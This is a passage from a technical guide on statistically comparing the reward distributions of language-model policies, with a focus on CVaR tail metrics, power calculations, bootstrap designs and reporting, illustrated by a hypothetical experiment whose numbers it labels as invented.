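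An independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful requests. All versions of RAD clearly beat the reference policy. Against Safe RLHF, the power-weighted version had the largest lead, with 30.4% wins, 20.7% losses and 48.9% ties. Because wins, losses and ties add up to 100%, their published standard deviations determine how much this lead varies, which gives a p-value of about 0.07.

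HC-RLHF and RAD retrain the policy for each limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead keeps the policy's weights fixed and trades off reward against cost while the policy generates a response.

### Null hypotheses for whole distributions

A developer may want to compare the reward distributions of two existing policies with a statistical test. The available tests have different null hypotheses, so a significant result can mean different things depending on the test.

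The null hypothesis when testing a quantile difference is that both policies have the same α-quantile of reward. Bootstrapping over prompts gives a confidence interval for the difference, and repeating this for many values of α gives a band around the difference curve. Rejecting the null at one value of α shows a difference only at that quantile. A claim about the whole curve needs a wider band or a correction for multiple comparisons, such as Holm's.

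The large-sample standard error of a quantile is √(α(1 − α)/n)/f, where f is the probability density at that quantile. *Multi-Agent Regime-Conditioned Diffusion (MARCD) for CVaR-Constrained Portfolio Decisions* (2025) gives the equivalent formula for the variance. Scores are often sparse in the tail, so f is small there and the standard error is large.

The null hypothesis of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is that the two policies' scores have the same distribution. For each threshold, the test compares the share of each policy's scores at or below that threshold. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. With n independent scores per policy, a difference above 1.36 · √(2/n) is significant at the 5% level. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the distributions differ, but not where they differ or which is better.

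The test is weak in the tails because the gap there can't exceed the tail's probability. If one policy fails catastrophically in 2% of responses and the other never does, those failures create a gap of 0.02, whether they score slightly below the rest or a thousand points below. A gap of that size reaches the threshold only with about 9,200 responses per policy.

A test can treat dominance as either the null hypothesis or the alternative. If the null is that A dominates B, rejecting it shows that A does not, but failing to reject it may only mean that there is too little data. If the null is that A does not dominate B, rejecting it would establish dominance. But no sample can prove that the two curves never cross if they come arbitrarily close at the extremes, as they may.

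Almost stochastic order, which Dror and colleagues brought to deep learning in 2019, therefore allows some crossing. *deep-significance* (2022), a software package and guide, traces it to work by del Barrio and colleagues. For the claim that A is better than B, the violation ratio is

ε = ∫ (Q_B(q) − Q_A(q))₊² dq / ∫ (Q_A(q) − Q_B(q))² dq

A ratio ε of 0 means that A dominates B, 1 means that B dominates A, and 0.5 favours neither. The null hypothesis is that ε is at least some threshold, often 0.5. Researchers reject it if an upper confidence bound on ε, called ε_min, is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, they can then conclude that less than half of the squared gap between the quantiles favours B, but not that everyone should prefer A.

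*Kompetencer* (2022), a study of skill classification in job advertisements, used the test to compare every pair of its models, with a Bonferroni correction. The scores for each model came from five random seeds, so the conclusions are about variation between training runs.

For language models, *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) adds a ratio for second-order dominance, which replaces each quantile with the integral of the quantiles up to that level, equal to α · CVaR_α at level α. To rank several models without fixing a threshold, it compares each model's violation ratio against all the others. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends first-order testing to several metrics at once and accounts for the dependence between them.

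### One pair of policies under different tests

Suppose policy D's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Policy E's quantiles are 49 points lower in the worst 2% and 1 point higher everywhere else. The loss of 0.02 × 49 offsets the gain of 0.98 × 1, so both policies have a mean of 50. The table gives approximate rates of significant results at the 5% level, calculated for 1,000 independent responses per policy.

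| Test | True difference | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Means | None | 5% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Largest gap of 0.02 | 8% |
| Quantile at 0.05 | E higher by 1 | 18% |
| Quantile at 0.01 | E lower by 49 | About 75% |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | E lower by 19 | Over 99% |
| Share of scores below 0 | 2% for E, none for D | Over 99% |
| Almost stochastic order, D over E | ε = 0.02 | Nearly always |

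The test of means works correctly, since its 5% rejection rate consists of false positives. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does little better, and most of its rejections come from the 1-point shift in ordinary responses, not from the failures.

The results of quantile tests depend heavily on the quantile level. At 0.05, E looks better because the quantile lies above its failures. At 0.01, the test can detect the failures, but E's estimated quantile is the tenth-lowest of 1,000 scores. If a sample has only 14 failures instead of the expected 20, many resamples have fewer than ten failures, and the interval includes zero. Counting scores below a threshold chosen in advance avoids this problem, provided the developer knows what counts as a failure.

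D also second-order dominates E, since its CVaR is higher at every tail fraction below 1 and equal at 1. A second-order test would often fail to detect this, because D's lead in accumulated quantiles is at most 0.98 points, while the difference in sample means has a standard error of 1.35.

Almost stochastic order detects the failures because it squares the gaps, so the 2% of responses with gaps of 49 points outweigh the 98% with gaps of 1. Squaring also makes the result depend on the reward scale. If the reward model scored every failure 0 instead of a negative number, the violation ratio for D over E would rise from 0.02 to 0.97, and the test would rank E higher.

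## Planning a comparison that can detect a tail difference

Policies D and E were fixed, so the only uncertainty came from their responses. To compare two training methods, researchers also have to repeat the training, and they should decide how to judge the result before they see it. This section plans a hypothetical experiment of this kind. Its numbers are invented except where they come from a named source.

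Method M maximises the mean of a learned reward, and method T maximises its CVaR at α = 0.05. They share the starting model, reward model, training prompts, algorithm and number of updates. In both methods the KL penalty stays outside the risk measure, because applying CVaR to the penalised reward would give them the same optimal policy. The comparison tests whether T's worst 5% of responses are better than M's when both policies have moved equally far from the reference policy.

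### Choices to fix in advance

| Choice | In this experiment |
|---|---|
| Primary metric | CVaR at α = 0.05 of the gold reward, pooled over responses to held-out prompts, then averaged over runs |
| Smallest difference of interest | 0.1 |
| KL budget | An average of 10 over all responses to held-out prompts |
| Tuning budget | 12 configurations per method, then new seeds for the chosen one |
| Gold reward | A model trained on separate human ratings, with one scale for all prompts |

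All differences are measured in standard deviations of a single response's gold reward. The smallest difference of interest should be based on what the scores mean to people, such as the smallest change in the tail that raters would notice.

If the researchers choose a single primary metric, they don't need to correct for multiple tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how such corrections raise the number of prompts a comparison needs. If the researchers also tested the mean and halved the significance level, each test would need about 21% more responses for the same power.

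The researchers adjust β during tuning until both methods meet the KL budget, so that the comparison is at equal KL. They keep every run after tuning, even if its KL misses the target, because dropping runs would be selection. They use a second judge to choose the best configuration so that the gold reward isn't used in tuning.

The metric pools all prompts, so the gold reward needs a single scale across them, which a plain Bradley-Terry model doesn't provide. Random noise in the judge also does more harm here than in a comparison of means, because it widens the distribution of scores while leaving the mean unchanged. If true scores are standard normal and the judge adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, CVaR at α = 0.05 falls from −2.06 to −2.31. Some of the "worst" responses are then ordinary ones that the judge scored too low. Averaging several judge calls for each response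 reduces this problem.

Scoring more responses can't correct for a poor choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, for judgements of safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Researchers comparing the methods should therefore repeat the scoring with another judge and have people rate a sample of each method's worst responses.

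They can also test the whole procedure on a comparison with no true difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same model. Here, they can split M's runs randomly into two groups and analyse the groups as if they came from different methods.

### The precision of an estimated CVaR

The general formula for CVaR is the maximum over η of η − (1/α) · E[(η − Z)₊], where Z is the reward. To estimate it from N independent responses, we replace the expectation with the sample average and use the sample's α-quantile as η. As with the CVaR gradient, small errors in η have little effect. An error of size e changes the result by an amount proportional to e², which shrinks faster than the other errors as N grows. For large N we can therefore set η to the true α-quantile, q. The estimate is then q minus the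 average of N independent values of (q − Z)₊/α, so its variance is

Var((q − Z)₊) / (α²N)

*Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) gives the same result for financial losses and credits it to Chen (2008). Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, prove it under weak conditions. The distribution function must be continuous and strictly increasing at q, and the lower tail must have a finite variance. Unlike the usual formula for a quantile's standard error, theirs doesn't need a positive probability density at q. But in a simulation where the density fell to zero at q, the approximation was accurate only for quite large samples. Reward scores could behave similarly if few responses fall between the failures and the ordinary answers.

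Dividing the standard deviation of the tail scores by the square root of their number gives too small a standard error for the tail mean. Suppose 10,000 scores follow a standard normal distribution. The lowest 500 have a standard deviation of about 0.37, which would give a standard error of 0.017, but the correct value is 0.025. This calculation ignores the chance variation in how many responses fall below q. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) also warns that treating the quantile as known understates the error.

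To detect a difference δ between two policies with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each policy needs

N = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / δ²

independent responses, where v is 1 for the mean and Var((q − Z)₊)/α² for CVaR. The table gives the results for normal scores and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations.

| Metric | Variance relative to the mean | Responses per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1,570 |
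| CVaR at α = 0.10 | 3.7 | 5,820 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 6.1 | 9,540 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 21 | 33,000 |

The second column also gives the number of responses needed to match the precision of the mean. CVaR at α = 0.05 uses only the lowest one in 20 responses, but it needs about six times as many responses as the mean, not 20 times, because normal scores within the tail are close together. The 0.05 quantile needs 4.5 times as many as the mean. *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk* (Yamai and Yoshiba, 2002) likewise found that CVaR needs a larger sample than a quantile for the same accuracy.

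### Why heavy tails need more responses

The variance formula squares each response's shortfall below q, so a few extreme scores can dominate it. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. With scores from that distribution, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, detecting a shift of 0.1 in CVaR at α = 0.05 takes about 88,000 responses per policy. Detecting the same shift in the mean still takes 1,570 responses per policy.

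The formula does not apply if the lower tail has infinite variance. Even with finite variance, errors can be larger than a normal approximation suggests. According to *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024), the threshold that the estimation error exceeds with probability δ can grow as √(1/δ) under heavy tails, but only as √log(2/δ) under Gaussian-like tails. For δ = 0.001, these factors are about 32 and 2.8.

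In simulations for *On E-Backtesting* (2026), detecting even quite large underestimates of tail losses usually took a large sample, and in the worst case the maximum of 6,000 observations was not enough. Detection took considerably fewer observations when the tails were lighter. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) notes that when agents are tested on random cases and losses can be as large as a, the number of tests that guarantees a fixed absolute error grows with a².

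These figures assume that the whole distribution shifts by the same amount. Risk-averse training is supposed to change the tail more than the rest, which can make a difference in CVaR easier to detect than a difference in means. Suppose M fails on 1% of responses, T fails on 0.5%, and every failure scores −10, while other scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference in CVaR at α = 0.05 is then about 0.83. Detecting it takes about 4,800 responses per policy, compared with 11,000 for the difference in means and about 4,700 for the difference in failure rates. Researchers should therefore use a pilot study to check the shape of the tail before choosing the number of responses.

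### Variation between training runs

The sample sizes so far are for two particular policies. Suppose the true CVaR of policies trained with the same method has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. With three runs per method, the standard error of the difference is at least

√(0.1²/3 + 0.1²/3) = 0.082

however many prompts the researchers use. With four degrees of freedom, the difference has to exceed 0.23 to be significant. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 0.31, three times the smallest difference of interest. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 17 runs per method, even with unlimited prompts.

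*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports a similar limit. It followed 27 independent lineages of a harness, the code that surrounds a language model, on a set of games. The changes in score had a standard deviation of 11.92 points between lineages, so the study had 80% power only for an average change of at least 6.4 to 6.7 points. Unlimited repeats of the evaluation would have lowered this minimum to about 5.9 points under one assumption about evaluation noise, and to 2.1 points under another that made the evaluations much noisier. Estimating evaluation noise in a pilot therefore shows whether money is better spent on repeats or on new runs.

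A power calculation also has to use the same unit as the final analysis. The plan for *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) called for 72 pairs of results per model and treated them as independent. The pairs came from only 36 tasks, and the final analysis used the task as its unit, so the planned power no longer applied. The paper instead reports the smallest effects that its 36 tasks could detect.

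### Dividing a budget between runs, prompts and responses

To divide a budget, it helps to write CVaR as an average of contributions. A response with score Z contributes

c = q − (q − Z)₊/α

All responses above the quantile contribute q, and those below it contribute much less. Methods for comparing averages then apply approximately to c. With R runs per method, n prompts that all policies answer, and K responses per prompt from each policy, the variance of the difference between the methods is about

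2σ²_run/R + σ²_diff/n + 2σ²_resp/(RnK)

Here σ²_diff is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the methods' contributions, and σ²_resp is the variance of one method's contributions between responses to the same prompt. The standard deviation between runs is 0.1, as before. Suppose the contribution variance of 6.1 is 2.0 from prompts plus 4.1 from responses, and the prompt effects of the two methods have correlation 0.75. Then σ²_diff is 2.0 + 2.0 − 2 × 0.75 × 2.0 = 1.0.

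Suppose also that one training run costs as much as generating and scoring 10,000 responses, and that each method has a budget worth 300,000 responses. With one response per prompt, the options include:

| Runs per method | Prompts | Standard error | Difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 | 0.082 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 0.046 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 2,500 | 0.037 | 0.11 |
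| 28 | 714 | 0.050 | 0.14 |

The best designs have 20 to 24 runs and similar precision. With 20 runs, the smallest detectable difference is 0.103, slightly above the target, so the researchers increase the budget by 10% and train 22 policies per method. This reduces the standard error to 0.034. Each policy answers 5,000 prompts, so its tail contains 250 responses.

All of this depends on the assumed variances, so a pilot helps to set the budget as well as choose the metric. Messing used a small pilot to predict which changes to an evaluation would improve its precision most. Allocating model calls based on those predictions roughly halved the estimation error on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, at the same cost.

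K should stay at 1 while new prompts are available, because a new prompt reduces both of the last two terms. Repeated responses become useful when prompts are scarce. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one to ten answers per question lowers the smallest detectable difference in accuracy from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

Prompts that share a source, such as a jailbreak template, carry less information than independent ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, scored a small mathematics model on 100 problems at a time. The score's standard deviation between draws was 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.24 when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The textbook formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of prompts per source and ρ is the correlation within a source. If our 5,000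 prompts came from 50 templates and ρ were 0.1, they would give about as much information as 460 independent prompts.

Qiu found that the textbook formula underestimated the increase in standard deviation by 13% to 21% on this benchmark, because it did not account for how the samples were drawn from a limited pool. A version that included this predicted the increase to within a few percent.

### Pairing by prompt

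Both methods answer the same prompts, so the prompt term uses σ²_diff. If each method had its own 5,000 prompts, the prompt term would be 4.0/n instead of 1.0/n, and the standard error with 22 runs would rise from 0.034 to 0.042. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) found that pairing reduced the variance in nearly all its comparisons, with or without automatic metrics added to the human ratings.

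Pairing can help less when comparing tails than when comparing means. Only the worst 5% of each method's responses have contributions that differ from q, so the two methods' contributions are strongly correlated only if the methods tend to fail on the same prompts. Pairing also doesn't reduce variation between runs.

The researchers should pair the two policies' contributions to CVaR, not take the CVaR of the differences in raw scores, which may not equal the difference in CVaR. Suppose one policy scores 2 and 0 on two prompts, and the other scores 0 and 2. At α = 0.5, both policies have a CVaR of 0, so the difference in CVaR is 0. But the differences in score are 2 and −2, which have a CVaR of −2.

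Wang compared two models on 500 programming tasks while they were being trained from the same checkpoint. With the models' results paired by task, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from sampling answers. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap between the models from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. This is an efficient way to distinguish two particular training runs, though not two training methods.

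### A bootstrap over runs and prompts

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, but useful when the estimator or the sampling scheme is complicated. This experiment has both complications. A hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples more than one level of the data, works as follows:

1. Draw 22 of M's runs with replacement, and separately 22 of T's. Some runs will appear several times and others not at all.
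2. Draw 5,000 prompts with replacement and use the same draw for every run of both methods, which preserves the pairing. If prompts share templates, draw whole templates instead.
3. For each run in the draw, collect its scores on those prompts and average the lowest 5%.
4. Average these CVaRs within each method and take the difference.
5. Repeat all of this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

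With one response per prompt, responses can't be resampled as a third level. Resampling runs and prompts together already counts the noise from individual responses about three times, but here that raises the standard error only from 0.034 to 0.036. Simulations by Zwingmann and Holzmann suggest that the ordinary bootstrap is valid for CVaR in large samples of independent scores.

With three runs per method, the first step can draw only ten different combinations of runs for each method, and one draw in nine repeats a single run three times. The standard deviation of the resampled averages is about 18% too small. The interval also ignores the uncertainty in estimating the variation between runs from only three runs, which Welch's test accounts for with a larger threshold. If run scores are normally distributed and noise from prompts is small, a nominal 95% interval from this bootstrap contains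 the true difference only about 80% of the time.

Resampling also can't produce a kind of run that didn't occur. If one run in ten ends in a badly degraded policy, a set of three runs will include no such policy 73% of the time.

Qiu measured the same weakness with software repositories instead of training runs. When 40 programming tasks came from eight repositories, a bootstrap over repositories gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 91% of the time. This fell to 82% with four repositories, 53% with two and zero with one. Widening the ordinary intervals with an estimate of ρ from earlier systems brought coverage back to 94% or 95%. Researchers who have only three runs could also use an estimate of the variation between runs from earlier experiments, if those experiments were similar enough. But Qiu's correction worked less well for the share of mathematics problems solved at least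 once in 16 attempts, which is not a simple average of the attempts. CVaR isn't a simple average of scores either, so the researchers should first test a correction like this on simulated data.

Confidence intervals and significance tests can also be unreliable when there are few prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated pass-or-fail benchmarks with between 3 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and both standard and bootstrap intervals did worse with fewer questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an example with 20 test items in which a refined bootstrap found a difference between equally good system prompts 12% of the time instead of 5%. A CVaR at α = 0.05 from 1,000 responses averages only 50 scores, so a tail estimate can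 have these small-sample problems even when the evaluation is large enough to estimate a mean.

If the responses are independent, Bowyer and colleagues' advice applies directly to the share of responses below a failure threshold. They recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact binomial interval tends to be wider than necessary.

### A hierarchical model

A hierarchical model estimates the sources of variation instead of resampling them. In this experiment, it would describe each contribution c as the sum of

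- an average for the method
- an effect of the training run
- an effect of the prompt
- an effect of that prompt under that method
- a remainder for the individual response

The quantity of interest is the difference between the two methods' averages. The statistical model treats the runs and prompts as random samples from larger populations. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a simpler version that does not include training runs. The paper shows that, for two language models, this version gives the same paired and clustered standard errors as Miller's formulas, and extends it to any number of models.

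Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also recommend stating such a model explicitly. Their report for NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in accuracy on the wider population. In our experiment, a test on one CVaR per run accounts for variation between runs and responses but not for the choice of prompts, so its standard error would be 0.031 instead of 0.034.

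In NIST's comparisons, hierarchical models gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. Those models were for pass-or-fail answers, whereas here about 95% of a policy's contributions have the same value and the rest can be very low. A model with normal errors therefore describes individual responses badly, although its averages may still be reliable with 5,000 prompts.

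A hierarchical model still needs enough runs. With three per method, it has only four degrees of freedom for estimating the variation between runs, and the estimate may be zero. A Bayesian version avoids a zero estimate by putting a prior on this variation, but with so few runs, the width of the interval depends heavily on that prior. The researchers should therefore base the prior on earlier experiments and show how the result changes under a wider prior.

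### Reporting the result

The planned standard error of 0.034 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.07. The researchers also use the smallest difference of interest, 0.1, as the margin for an equivalence test. If the methods are identical, the experiment has about a 78% chance of establishing equivalence. The following paragraphs use invented results again to show how the researchers could report each outcome.

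If the experiment shows a difference:

> The average score of the worst 5% of responses was 0.19 standard deviations higher after CVaR training than after mean training (95% interval 0.12 to 0.26; 22 runs per method, 5,000 shared prompts). The whole interval lies above 0.1, the smallest difference of interest. Average KL was 10.1 after CVaR training and 9.9 after mean training. CVaR training lowered the mean gold reward by 0.05 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.09). All runs used the same learned reward model, so the result may not hold for other reward models.

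If the difference is too small to matter:

> The average score of the worst 5% of responses was 0.02 standard deviations higher after CVaR training than after risk-neutral training (90% interval −0.04 to 0.08; 22 runs per method, 5,000 shared prompts). The interval lies within the ±0.1 margin set in the study plan before training. By that standard, the two objectives are equivalent in the tail at this KL budget and with this reward model.

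If the result is undecided:

> The average score of the worst 5% of responses was 0.05 standard deviations higher after CVaR training (95% interval −0.02 to 0.12; 22 runs per method, 5,000 shared prompts). The data are compatible with no difference and with a difference larger than 0.1. The 90% interval, −0.01 to 0.11, extends beyond the equivalence margin, so the experiment establishes neither a difference nor equivalence.

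In the undecided case, calculating power from the observed difference would give no information beyond the p-value, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* points out. The researchers may want to train more policies instead, but if they double the number of runs and test again at the 5% level, the overall chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. They can keep it at 5% by planning both tests in advance and requiring p below 0.029 in each.
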